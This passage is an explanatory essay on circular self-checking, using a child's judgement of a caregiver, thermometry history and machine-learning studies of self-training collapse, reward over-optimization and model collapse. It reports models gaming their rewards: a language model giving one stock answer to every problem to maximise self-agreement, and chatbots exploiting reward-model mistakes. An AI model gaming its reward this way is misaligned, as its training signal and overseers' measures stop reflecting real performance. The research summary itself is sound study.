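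The child seems better placed than Roxanne because she has two sources to compare. Suppose her caregiver touches her thirty times in a month, and eighteen of the touches are cold. She is convinced that he is fond of her, so she attributes those to the weather and discounts them. The remaining twelve all agree with her detector. She concludes that touch is an excellent guide to affection when it is working properly, and that her detector must be right because it keeps agreeing with such a good guide.

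If she had counted every touch, the two would have agreed only 40 per cent of the time. Her gate produced the perfect record, and would have produced the same record from one warm touch and twenty-nine cold ones.

She can still learn something from the comparison if she doesn't control which readings count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alvin Goldman's point that if your eyesight were unreliable at random, it would give you many contradictory beliefs, and you would soon notice. If it were wrong in a consistent way, your beliefs would fit together and you would go on trusting it. Similarly, damaged skin that gives random readings will give different ones for the same hand within a few seconds, while skin that makes everything feel slightly warm will give the same reading every time.

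Some philosophers therefore think that circular checking can be respectable. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* says that a critical listener can learn a good deal about a witness's reliability from the witness's own account, if it is long and detailed. But it calls it dogmatic to believe that a witness is reliable only because he says so, and foolish to consult a crystal ball about its own accuracy. *What’s the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) also defends, with qualifications, using a questionable source to assess itself. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to answer the objection to reliabilism, so philosophers needn't reject the reasoning entirely.

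For the child, the long account would be a record of every touch, made before she decided which ones to believe. She might find from it that his hands are warm only when visitors are present. She could not have learned that from her twelve selected touches, or by asking a crystal ball whether it is reliable.

### What this leaves for a designer

Someone who defends the circle can fairly argue that people can't check perception, memory and reasoning without using at least one of them, so anyone who bans all circular support will end up believing nothing. Titelbaum reports that James Van Cleve argued that a theory which avoids bootstrapping altogether will fall into scepticism. On this view, some circularity is unavoidable, and it does no harm if the source is reliable.

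Alston's defence works only if the source is in fact reliable. He later admitted that it offered "a stone instead of bread", in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A crystal-ball gazer can also say that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. People want to know which sources to trust, and they can't learn that from a defence that works equally well for all of them.

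Suppose an engineer builds two machines that re-anchor their concepts to a sensor. The machines are identical except that one has an accurate sensor and the other has a sensor that always reads 0.3 too high. Each machine trains its detectors on its own sensor, then records almost perfect agreement between them. According to the reliabilist, only the machine with the accurate sensor has justified beliefs. That may well be right, but the engineer still can't tell from the records which machine to switch off.

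A philosopher can defend ordinary perception on practical grounds. Alston once argued that we have no alternative to the ways of forming beliefs that are already firmly established in our lives. Engineers do have alternatives, because they choose the sensor, and a new sensor isn't established in anyone's life. Circular reasoning also can't restore an agent's trust in a source once the agent has a good reason to doubt it. If a doctor tells the child that the nerves in her skin are damaged, she can't regain confidence in touch by touching more things.

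### Readings that a belief has shaped

So far the child's beliefs have affected only which readings she accepts. In the pain experiments, expectations also altered what people felt. In *1. An epistemic puzzle*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel asks whether such an experience can support the belief that helped produce it.

In Siegel's example, Jill fears for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. She takes what she sees as evidence and becomes surer that he is angry. Siegel argues that this isn't reasonable, even though it may seem so to Jill. Because her fear produced the experience, the experience can't support what she feared in the way that seeing an angry face normally would.

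Seeing an angry face normally gives a certain amount of support to the belief that the person is angry. *Experience and Epistemic Structure* explains that Siegel holds that Jill's experience gives less support than this from the start. This differs from having the support outweighed or cancelled, as would happen if a friend told Jill that she always imagines people are cross. Jill may have no such friend and no idea that her fear has affected what she sees.

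The obvious objection is that Jill can't be blamed for this, because Jack looks angry to her and she has no reason to distrust her eyes. Siegel's later post, *3. Weakening the power of experience*, grants that both answers can seem plausible. One can accept that Jill has behaved sensibly and still deny that her evidence is any good, just as Roxanne may be an honest and careful driver who knows nothing about her gauge.

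Philosophers also disagree about what weakens the experience. In the discussion under Siegel's *2. (Ir)rational perception*, a reader asked why her explanation should be the best one, and she named reliabilists who think the fault is that experiences like Jill's are unreliable. The two explanations have different implications when a belief improves perception. An experienced gold prospector has learned to see at once that a nugget is gold, while a novice may see gold because he wants it. A reliabilist can approve of the expert's perception without worrying about how his beliefs came to affect what he sees.

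Both sides would mark down the child's reading if an unfounded belief had warmed it. In the earlier example, her expectation made a touch of 0.2 feel like 0.33. If she treats that as a fresh observation, she counts her belief twice. If she knew how much weight her expectation had, she could undo the damage:

true reading = (felt reading − *w* × expectation) / (1 − *w*)

Here *w* is that weight, and the formula takes her back to 0.2. But the researchers could estimate *w* only because they controlled the temperature of the metal plate. The child can compare her feelings only with other feelings, so the correction needs a further check.

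### Weber's gravity waves

Scientists face the same regress when they look for something new. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should ring faintly when a wave passes. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their detectors weren't good enough. To decide which, they needed to know whether a good detector should find anything, and that depended on whether waves of the strength Weber claimed were arriving.

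The sociologist Harry Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*. A good detector is one that finds the effect if it exists, but scientists need a good detector to learn whether it exists. Normally they avoid this circle because they agree on what the result should look like. If a thermometer in a school laboratory reads 60 °C in boiling water, for example, everyone concludes that the thermometer is broken. In new areas of research there is no such agreement, and Collins concluded that the scientists in Weber's case settled the matter by social negotiation because the experiments couldn't settle it.

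Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good reasons to reject his results. They fed pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their method of analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, so the critics tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also discovered that he had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's when the two recordings used different clock times and the signals were more than four hours apart.

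The clock error is the most useful part for the child, because the critics could find it without knowing whether gravitational waves existed. Similarly, she can put her hand in a bowl of warm water to check whether she has lost feeling, without needing any opinion about her caregiver.

Collins replied, though, that the test pulses prove something about gravitational waves only if scientists agree that waves would affect a bar in much the same way. The bowl of water has the same weakness. It shows that the child can feel warmth, but not whether a warm hand means that its owner is fond of her. No single calibration would have been enough, but Franklin's case is strong because the critics had several lines of argument with different weak points.

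### How thermometers improved without a standard

The history of the thermometer is more encouraging, because the first makers had no correct thermometer to copy. Hasok Chang describes their problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer shows how far its mercury has expanded. To turn that into a temperature, its maker had to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, and nobody could measure that without a thermometer.

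The choice of liquid affected a thermometer's readings. If makers marked a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into a hundred equal parts, the two would agree at both ends. But when the mercury stood at 50, the alcohol would stand at about 44, and a water thermometer would read about 26. Each liquid expands evenly on a scale defined by its own expansion, so a mercury thermometer checked against its own scale will always pass, like Roxanne's gauge.

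In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without deciding in advance which liquid was right. He assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must agree when they measure the same thing. If they disagree, that type can't be giving the true temperature in general, whatever that temperature is.

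Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. Regnault compared ones made with different kinds of glass and found that they could differ by several degrees, even though they agreed at the fixed points. Air thermometers agreed closely when he changed the glass, and also when he changed the density of the air inside. One reason is that glass also expands when heated. Air expands roughly 150 times as much as glass, while mercury expands only about seven times as much, so differences in the glass affect an air thermometer far less.

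Agreement of this sort doesn't establish that air thermometers are right, because they could all be wrong in the same way. Regnault's test can only eliminate candidates, but it can do so with very few assumptions, and it put mercury, the favourite of many earlier experimenters, at real risk of elimination.

Chang places this within a longer process he calls *epistemic iteration*, in which people use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which may then correct the first. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted early thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with what they felt. Later, they trusted thermometers over touch. If someone moved one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water would feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, and people would accept the thermometer's reading instead. After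 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature in terms of heat and work, physicists used existing thermometers to estimate how far those thermometers departed from his scale.

Chang compares this to his own glasses. He can't see the scratches on the lenses without wearing them, but when he puts them on he can see the scratches quite clearly in a mirror, even through the faulty lenses. A standard can therefore help reveal its own defects, as long as it is good enough to start with and the defects don't prevent their own detection.

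### Whether a single agent can do the same

Thermometry had several advantages that the child may lack. Experimenters could build many instruments, vary one part at a time, and repeat measurements. Their rough starting point, the feeling of heat, was usually right about large differences. They also had little to gain from any particular number. Some did have favourites. Jean-André De Luc, for example, argued at length for mercury, but his rivals could make their own thermometers, and he couldn't discard their readings.

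A machine could have the first two advantages. An engineer could make two copies of it, give them different expectations about the same person, and play both the same recorded touch. Suppose one copy expects 0.8, the other expects 0.3, and the true reading is 0.2. If expectation has a weight of 0.21 in both copies, as it did on average for pain, the first will register the touch as 0.326 and the second as 0.221. Dividing the 0.105 gap between these results by the 0.5 gap between the expectations gives the weight, 0.21. The engineer can then work back to the true reading of 0.2 without having known it beforehand.

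This is Regnault's test in another form, and it removes one part of the circularity. It works only if expectation affects both copies equally and in the simple way the formula assumes. It also misses anything the copies share. If the caregiver had been holding a mug of tea when the touch was recorded, both copies would receive a reading of 0.9, the correction would return 0.9, and the copies' agreement would not be evidence of whether he cares.

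The child can't copy herself or replay a hug. She can compare touch with tone of voice, but her opinion of her caregiver can influence how she perceives both, so they are less independent than two thermometers made of different glass. Her best substitute is to test her sense of touch on something that stays the same, such as a blanket. If the blanket feels softer on days when she feels loved, she can tell that her mood is altering her sense of touch. That gives her a reason to be careful, though her mood may affect how a blanket and a caregiver's hand feel by different amounts.

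She also has a lot to gain from one particular answer. Regnault gave up on mercury at high temperatures when his mercury thermometers disagreed. If the child's touch cue and her detector disagree, she can blame the cue, as she did with the cold mornings, and nobody else has readings that would stop her. An agent working alone can still catch random faults and some of its own bias if it decides beforehand what would count as failure and keeps every result. It has to keep to that decision when an unwelcome result arrives, even though its detector will produce the most reasons to abandon it then.

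## Drift over repeated cycles

A child does herself little harm by making one exception for a cold morning. But she will re-anchor her detector thousands of times before she grows up, and each cycle may leave a small error. The accumulated error can settle at a low or high level, or keep growing, depending on how much of each reading comes from her own beliefs.

### A model of the error

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a child or a machine. It follows the detector's error, *e*, which is how far its estimate lies above the truth. If the child's caregiver deserves a 2 out of 10 for affection and she gives him a 3, then *e* is 1. Four other numbers determine how the error changes:

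- *k* is the update strength, the fraction of the mismatch between reading and estimate that she corrects in one cycle.
- *s* is the share of each reading that her own concept supplies. It runs from 0 to 1, like the weight *w* of expectation in the pain experiments.
- *b* is a constant bias in the readings she accepts, such as the extra warmth from his mugs of tea.
- *d* is the drift between one anchoring and the next, because he changes or her representations do.

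Each reading contains a share *s* of her present error, plus the bias, so it lies *s* × *e* + *b* above the truth. She moves her estimate a fraction *k* of the way towards that reading, and then the drift adds *d*:

next *e* = *e* + *k* × (*s* × *e* + *b* − *e*) + *d*

Collecting the terms in *e* gives:

next *e* = (1 − *k*(1 − *s*)) × *e* + *k* × *b* + *d*

The error comes to rest when the next *e* is the same as the present one, which happens at:

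resting *e* = (*k* × *b* + *d*) / (*k*(1 − *s*))

Suppose *k* is 0.5, *b* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.1, and the child starts with no error at all. Her error after a given number of cycles then depends on *s*:

| Cycles | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 3.00 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.49 | 7.50 |

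When *s* is 0, each cycle removes half of her error and adds 0.15 of new error, so her error settles at 0.3. Of that, 0.1 is the bias in the cue, which she can't remove by re-anchoring to the same cue. The other 0.2 comes from drift, and a stronger update would reduce it. If *k* were 1, her total error would settle at 0.2.

When *s* is 0.8, only a fifth of each reading comes from outside her own head, so each cycle removes a tenth of her error. The cue and the drift haven't changed, but the error now settles at 1.5, five times as high as before. It takes about 22 cycles to cover nine-tenths of the distance to that level, instead of four.

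When *s* is 1, nothing removes the error, so it grows by 0.15 every cycle until her rating reaches the top of the ten-point scale. If he deserves a 2, she will be giving him a 10 after 54 cycles. Without any bias or drift, her initial error would stay the same forever.

She can't work out *s* or the size of her error from the mismatches she sees. Once her error has settled, the reading is *d* / *k*, or 0.2, below her estimate, whether *s* is 0 and her error is 0.3 or *s* is 0.8 and her error is 1.5. When *s* is 1, every reading is 0.1 above her estimate, so her caregiver always seems slightly fonder of her than she thought.

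Re-anchoring twice as often would halve the drift between anchors to 0.05. This would lower the resting error from 0.3 to 0.2 when *s* is 0, and from 1.5 to 1 when *s* is 0.8. But when *s* is 1, her error would grow by 0.2 in the time it used to grow by 0.15, because she would add 0.1 per cycle and go through twice as many cycles.

Errors without a consistent direction do less damage, but they also build up. Suppose there is no bias, and the drift is equally likely to go up or down, with a typical size of 0.1. Her error then stays around 0.12 when *s* is 0 and around 0.23 when *s* is 0.8. When *s* is 1, its typical size grows to 1 after a hundred cycles and 2 after four hundred.

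If *s* were 0.21, the average weight for people's own pain, the resting error would be 0.38, not much worse than 0.3. If the child also learned half as fast from readings that contradict her, the error would be 0.63. No one knows whether *s* is anywhere near 0.21 for a concept like "he cares about me".

### Training on guesses

Engineers have built many systems whose *s* is close to 1, and they can measure the error because they keep an answer key. An early example is *pseudo-labelling*, a way to train an image classifier when only a few images have labels. The network learns from the labelled images, guesses labels for the rest, and trains on its guesses as if they were correct.

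Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied what happens when a network trains on its own wrong guesses. The network becomes more confident in those guesses, which makes them harder to correct later. Researchers in this field call this problem *confirmation bias*.

In one test, the network had true labels for 500 of about 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. With plain pseudo-labelling, its error rate was about 52 per cent. A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error rate of about 44 per cent, on a slightly different set of test images, so the guessed labels seem to have increased the error. With 4,000 true labels, pseudo-labelling cut the error rate from about 19 per cent to about 11. Learning from guessed labels apparently helps only if they are accurate enough to begin with.

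Arazo and colleagues found two remedies. The network trained on batches of 100 images, of which on average only about one had a true label. Including at least 16 true labels in every batch lowered the error from 52 per cent to 35 per cent. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident, alone lowered it to 32 per cent. Using both remedies lowered it to below 14 per cent.

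In the model's terms, the extra true labels lower *s*. But with 64 true labels in every batch, the error went back up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the network was seeing the same 500 photographs over and over. A child who learned about affection only from a few obvious hugs might similarly struggle to recognize it in a lift home from a party.

### Rewarding agreement

More recent systems use reinforcement learning to train on their own judgement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it.

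This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer. If a model gets a problem right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three attempts will be right about 65 per cent of the time, so on average the reward favours the correct answer. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 35 per cent of the time, and the reward favours a mistake.

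Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. Its peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. When trained on two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers. On the third and hardest set, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, its accuracy rose as fast as the other model's for a while, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed, while the other model kept improving.

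The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had learned to agree with itself by giving the same answer to every problem. After the collapse, it produced more or less random text followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was suddenly going very well. Training for longer on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse.

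The most useful comparison for re-anchoring is a version with a fixed standard. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training and used the winning answers as labels throughout. Many of those answers must have been wrong, but training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had at its peak when the labels were updated during training. In the recursion, a saved label is biased but doesn't change with the learner, so *b* is above 0 and *s* is 0. The error is then limited to what was in the original labels. When the model votes again at every step, its new mistakes also enter the labels.

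Training on easier problems also helped. The model made three full passes through the easiest third of DAPO without collapsing. Shafayat and colleagues could identify these problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed.

The collapse doesn't seem to be limited to voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reward a language model for agreeing with itself with methods that reward it for being confident. With every method, performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended mostly on the starting model, not on the training setup. He and colleagues argue that all these methods make a model favour the answers it already favoured. That helps as long as the answers it is confident in tend to be right.

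They also had some success with rewards that are not based on the model's own confidence, but rely on the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. In their tests, models trained this way kept improving without the usual collapse, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Why many problems collapse together

He and colleagues found that training was stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led the model to exploit its own reward. On small sets they saw no collapse even when the model's most frequent initial answers were all wrong. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar result with only 30 problems. They suggested that the model quickly settles on an answer to each problem, after which all its solutions agree and the reward provides no further training signal.

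*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a theory of why size matters. Reinforcing the favourite answer to a single problem makes that answer more likely. Ding argues that the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem because the problems share parameters. Some parameters affect only one problem and are updated only by reinforcement on that problem. Others push all the answers in the same direction, such as towards a certain number, and are updated by reinforcement on every problem.

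A small shared push tends to grow as long as the model's answers to most problems vary between attempts. Once the model gives mostly the same answer to a problem, the push has less and less effect there. In the simplest version of the theory, with two possible answers and three attempts at each problem, this change happens when the model gives its most common answer about 79 per cent of the time. Adding more problems slows learning on each one, which gives the shared push more time to grow before the model's answers settle.

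In Ding's simulations, the model collapsed when the following quantity passed about 2.6:

*λ*² × *N* × *G*

Here *N* is the number of problems, *λ* is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the model initially gives its most common answer 62 per cent of the time, *G* is about 0.51. It can then handle about 500 problems before it collapses if *λ* is 0.1, but only about 125 if *λ* is 0.2.

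Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it caused the collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the theory's predictions for individual training runs were correct no more often than always predicting a collapse would have been. Discouraging the network from overusing one answer didn't solve the problem, because the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

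Nobody has looked for this effect in value concepts, but it could plausibly arise there. The child has to interpret many separate events, such as a shout, a missed visit and a cold hand on the shoulder. She could form a view of each, or a general habit of giving her caregiver the benefit of the doubt. If every excuse that satisfies her strengthens both that excuse and the general habit, the habit will grow fastest while she is unsure what to make of any one event. Firm views about a few events early on would protect her, even if some were mistaken.

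### Keeping the original data

In the experiments so far, a model's own answers served as its reward. Other research uses a model's output as training data for the next model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *model collapse* for the decline that can follow.

In one experiment, researchers started with a small language model trained on encyclopedia articles. The model generated an artificial dataset the same size as the original, a second model trained on that dataset and generated another, and the process continued for nine generations. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real text, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text. The first model scored 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation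 also received a random tenth of the original text, performance declined only slightly. The two versions also differed in length of training, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

Rare events disappear first. If an event occurs once in a thousand readings, a sample of a thousand will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A model trained only on that sample can't produce the missing event, so the next sample won't contain it either. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in a simple case where each generation learns only from the last, the variety in the data eventually shrinks to nothing while the model drifts arbitrarily far from the original. Random sampling error is enough to cause this without any bias, just as it was enough to make the child's error wander when *s* was 1.

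The child runs this risk if her caregiver goes away for a year and she maintains her idea of him from memory. If each time she recalls only what she recalled the time before, she may forget early on the one time he apologized to her, and never remember it again.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this research mostly assumed that new data *replace* old data. In practice, they argued, new data are added to old data. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories both ways. With replacement, each generation predicted real stories worse than the one before. When they kept the original stories and added each generation's output, later models did as well as the first or slightly better.

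More data alone doesn't stop the models from getting worse. In another version of the experiment, a purely artificial dataset replaced the old data and grew at the same rate as the accumulated data had. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

For a simple statistical model they could show why. With replacement, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulate, the tenth generation's output makes up only a tenth of the pile, and its contribution to the error is about a hundredth of the first generation's. The contributions therefore add up like this:

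1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. With the growing artificial dataset, the contributions add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

The two groups agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reproduced the collapse under replacement, and Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a tenth of the original text prevents most of it. They disagree about which of these situations resembles the real world, and partly about what should count as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit, so a model can get worse without collapsing. In their experiment with pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly even with the original photographs in the training data, and later models stopped drawing details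 such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that a model trained on such a mix of real and generated data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

An agent that re-anchors should keep its readings as well as the opinion it formed from them. After fifty revisions, the opinion may contain little of what first justified it, but the recorded readings will be unchanged.

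### Where an imperfect filter leads

An agent could also generate its own data and have a separate verifier reject the bad examples. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this arrangement with a somewhat inaccurate verifier in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. The verifier only accepts or rejects examples, without telling the learner the right answer.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the true value is 6, the learner's estimate is 9, and the verifier's estimate is 7. The learner produces a large number of examples scattered around 9, with a standard deviation of 2. The verifier accepts those between 5 and 9, and the learner takes their average as its new estimate. After one round the estimate is about 7.55. After two it is 7.16, after three 7.05, and it eventually settles at 7.

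The learner's error has fallen from 3 to 1, entirely because of the verifier. But the learner will never reach the true value of 6, and if it had started at 6.2, the same procedure would have moved it away from the truth, to 7. Yi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression, showing that the learner ends up with the verifier's belief wherever it started, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final result.

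A mildly biased verifier usually helps at first, because filtering immediately removes a lot of random error. Later, the verifier's bias outweighs this benefit, and progress stops or reverses. A few good rounds therefore don't show that the verifier is sound.

Experiments with images fitted this account. Yi and colleagues started with a network trained to draw digits on only 500 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, it drew new digits, a verifier picked the most realistic tenth, and the network retrained on those. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the pictures improved quickly and then levelled off, nearly as good as those from a network trained on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits stopped helping earlier, and some eventually made the pictures worse. Without a verifier, the pictures deteriorated badly.

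Suppose the child imagines how her caregiver would behave in various situations, and her grandmother tells her which scenes sound like him. After enough of these conversations, the child will share her grandmother's opinion of him, which is good if her grandmother knows him well.

The result depends on the verifier keeping its own belief while the learner changes. If the child judges the scenes herself, using her current idea of him, the range she accepts is always centred on her current estimate. The average of what she accepts then equals that estimate, so it doesn't change. Yi and colleagues make the same point about training without a verifier, where more data can reduce the random error but nothing moves the learner towards the truth. This is the case *s* = 1 without bias or drift.

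### When repetition helps

Repeated cycles can also improve a learner, as long as each cycle brings in new outside information. The clearest evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

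Much like the child's detector, the reward model is a learned substitute for case-by-case human judgment. It is only approximately right, and a chatbot that trains against it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's score keeps rising, while the answers improve only for a while and then often get worse. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

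One remedy is to go back to people, ask them to compare the chatbot's latest answers, and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether doing this repeatedly fixes the problem or only postpones it. They replaced the people with a much larger reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. In each of four rounds, the larger model compared answers to 1,000 instructions.

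Repeating the training cycle reduced over-optimization. In the first round, a chatbot's true score fell below zero if it trained for long enough. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved just as far from its starting point, and the reward model matched the preferences it was meant to predict much more closely. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained at the end with every method the researchers tried.

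Two choices made a large difference. The first was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, which worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of the same size. This fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' findings on keeping old data, although here the old data were all genuine comparisons. The second was to restart the chatbot from its original state in every round. Chatbots that continued from the previous round often kept flaws they had already learned, even though the reward model had improved.

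The child is more like the chatbots that carried on. She can get better evidence about her caregiver, but she can't start over with him without the habits she has formed. If she has learned not to talk about the missed visits, a more accurate detector won't by itself make her bring them up.

The success of the later rounds also depended on a standard that the chatbot couldn't influence. The large reward model's preferences were fixed before the experiment began, so *s* was 0 for the comparisons, and the researchers defined *b* as 0 by treating those preferences as the truth. Real people may come to like a chatbot's habits after months of talking to it, and then their comparisons would partly reflect the system they are supposed to correct.

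### From answer keys to caregivers

The child still has a cue, unlike the self-rewarding language models, whose reward came entirely from their own answers. Even with strong expectations, she feels some of the actual coldness of a hand. The recursion suggests that this matters a great deal, since any *s* below 1 gives her error a limit. She therefore probably won't end up like a mathematics model that gives the same answer to every problem. She is more likely to settle somewhere too high and stay there as long as her circumstances don't change.

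The advice to keep old data also needs changing, because a caregiver's affection can cool over time, whereas the right answer to a mathematics problem stays the same. Suppose the child keeps every reading and weights them all equally, and after a hundred readings of 8 his affection falls to 2. It will take another hundred readings to bring her average down to 5. A detector that corrects a tenth of the mismatch with each reading would get below 5 after seven. The old readings are worth keeping so that she can compare how he used to treat her with how he treats her now, but she should not simply average the two.

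The researchers in these experiments could also see when training went wrong. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1 per cent of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop. The child has no such answers, and the mismatch she sees looks the same whether her error is small or large. Her closest substitute is a fact that her detector didn't help to produce, such as how many of the visits he promised last year he actually made.

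## Scheduled anchoring

A child can correct her opinion of a caregiver by checking a list of the visits he promised and made, but she may prefer to check it after a month in which he came every week. Similarly, a man who suspects that he can't afford his electricity bill may leave the envelope unopened until payday. Both let the answer they expect determine when they check, even if they read the record correctly.

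Choosing when to re-anchor can bias a detector even if every reading is accurate. In the earlier example, half of the caregiver's touches are warm and half are cold, with a true average of 0.55. If the child re-anchors only when she expects a warm touch, and is right four times in five, her detector will settle at 0.76.

*Scheduled anchoring* removes this choice by setting the times in advance or drawing them at random. If the man opens all his post on Saturday mornings, he will open the bill this Saturday however much he dreads it. If the child re-anchors on every tenth touch, she will use cold touches about as often as they occur, and her detector will settle near 0.55. Neither rule stops them from discounting what they find. The man can notice the word "estimated" beside the meter reading and decide that he really owes half as much, and the child can decide that the tenth touch doesn't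 count.

### Four ways to set the time

With *fixed intervals*, the agent takes whatever reading is available at each scheduled time and updates its detector by the usual rule. If something changes just after a check, the detector will be wrong until the next one. Fixed intervals can also coincide with another cycle. A child who checks every Sunday evening, when her caregiver has had two days' rest, will learn only how he treats her when he is rested.

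*Random times* avoid this but leave uneven gaps. In an example from *Statistical Constraints* (2014), inspectors visit each site once every five days on average, with gaps that roughly follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a visit in the next day is then about 18 per cent, whether the last visit was yesterday or three weeks ago. But about one gap in twenty will be longer than 15 days. On average, the last visit will have been five days ago, compared with two and a half days if visits came exactly every five days. With the same number of checks, the child's detector would therefore have about twice as long to drift.

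With *triggered checks*, a measurement sets the time. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) uses a rule of this kind for equipment that wears out. Without its minimum wait and its adjustment for the number of worn parts, the rule is:

time to next check = longest wait × (1 − measured wear / wear limit)

If the longest wait between checks is 30 days, a part worn to 80 per cent of its limit gets its next check in 6 days. If a faulty gauge shows only 50 per cent for that part, the next check comes in 15 days, so the fault that hides the wear also delays the next check. A child who checks more often when she is worried has the same problem, because an excuse that reassures her also postpones the next check.

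She could instead re-anchor whenever a reading is unusually far from her estimate. But in the earlier model of drift, a large error produces no bigger a difference between the two than a small one, so any threshold high enough to avoid re-anchoring the most accurate detector would also avoid re-anchoring the others.

In a *full reset*, the agent replaces its detector with a copy it saved earlier, which undoes every change since then, good or bad. The agent takes no reading during the reset, so it can't interfere by explaining one away. But the reset also brings back any mistakes in the saved copy.

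### The error that remains without drift

The same model shows how much better timing can achieve if the agent still judges its own readings. More frequent anchoring shrinks *d*, the drift between one anchoring and the next. If *d* could reach 0, the update strength *k* would cancel out of the formula for the resting error and leave:

resting *e* = *b* / (1 − *s*)

Here *b* is still the bias in the accepted readings, and *s* the share of each reading that the agent's own concept supplies. With *k* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.1, the resting error falls like this:

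| Drift between anchors (*d*) | Resting error, *s* = 0 | Resting error, *s* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The child's error in the last column can't fall below 0.5 because, at that point, her readings match her estimate. Her concept contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of error to each reading and the bias adds 0.1, so both the readings and the estimate are 0.5 too high. Checking more often, even every minute, would not reduce the error.

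A schedule can lower *b* if part of the bias came from her choice of moments, but it doesn't affect *s*, which depends on how she perceives and judges each touch.

### Starting again every thousand steps

The best direct evidence on schedules comes from *test-time adaptation*, in which an image classifier keeps learning while in use. A classifier trained on clear photographs may later have to handle fog, blur or a dirty lens. The new images come without correct labels, so the classifier learns from its own predictions, usually by becoming more confident in them. This carries the same risk of confirmation bias as pseudo-labelling.

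In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test long enough to show the long-term effects of this. Each run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. One kind of corruption fades as another grows, with the two balanced so that the images stay about equally hard for a classifier that doesn't adapt. All but one of the leading methods tested eventually became less accurate than the classifier they had started from, which the researchers call collapse.

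Their own method, RDumb, restores the original classifier every 1,000 steps, with 64 images in each step. Between resets it uses the learning rule of an existing method called ETA. A more elaborate method, EATA, adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly:

| Test | No adaptation | ETA | EATA | RDumb |
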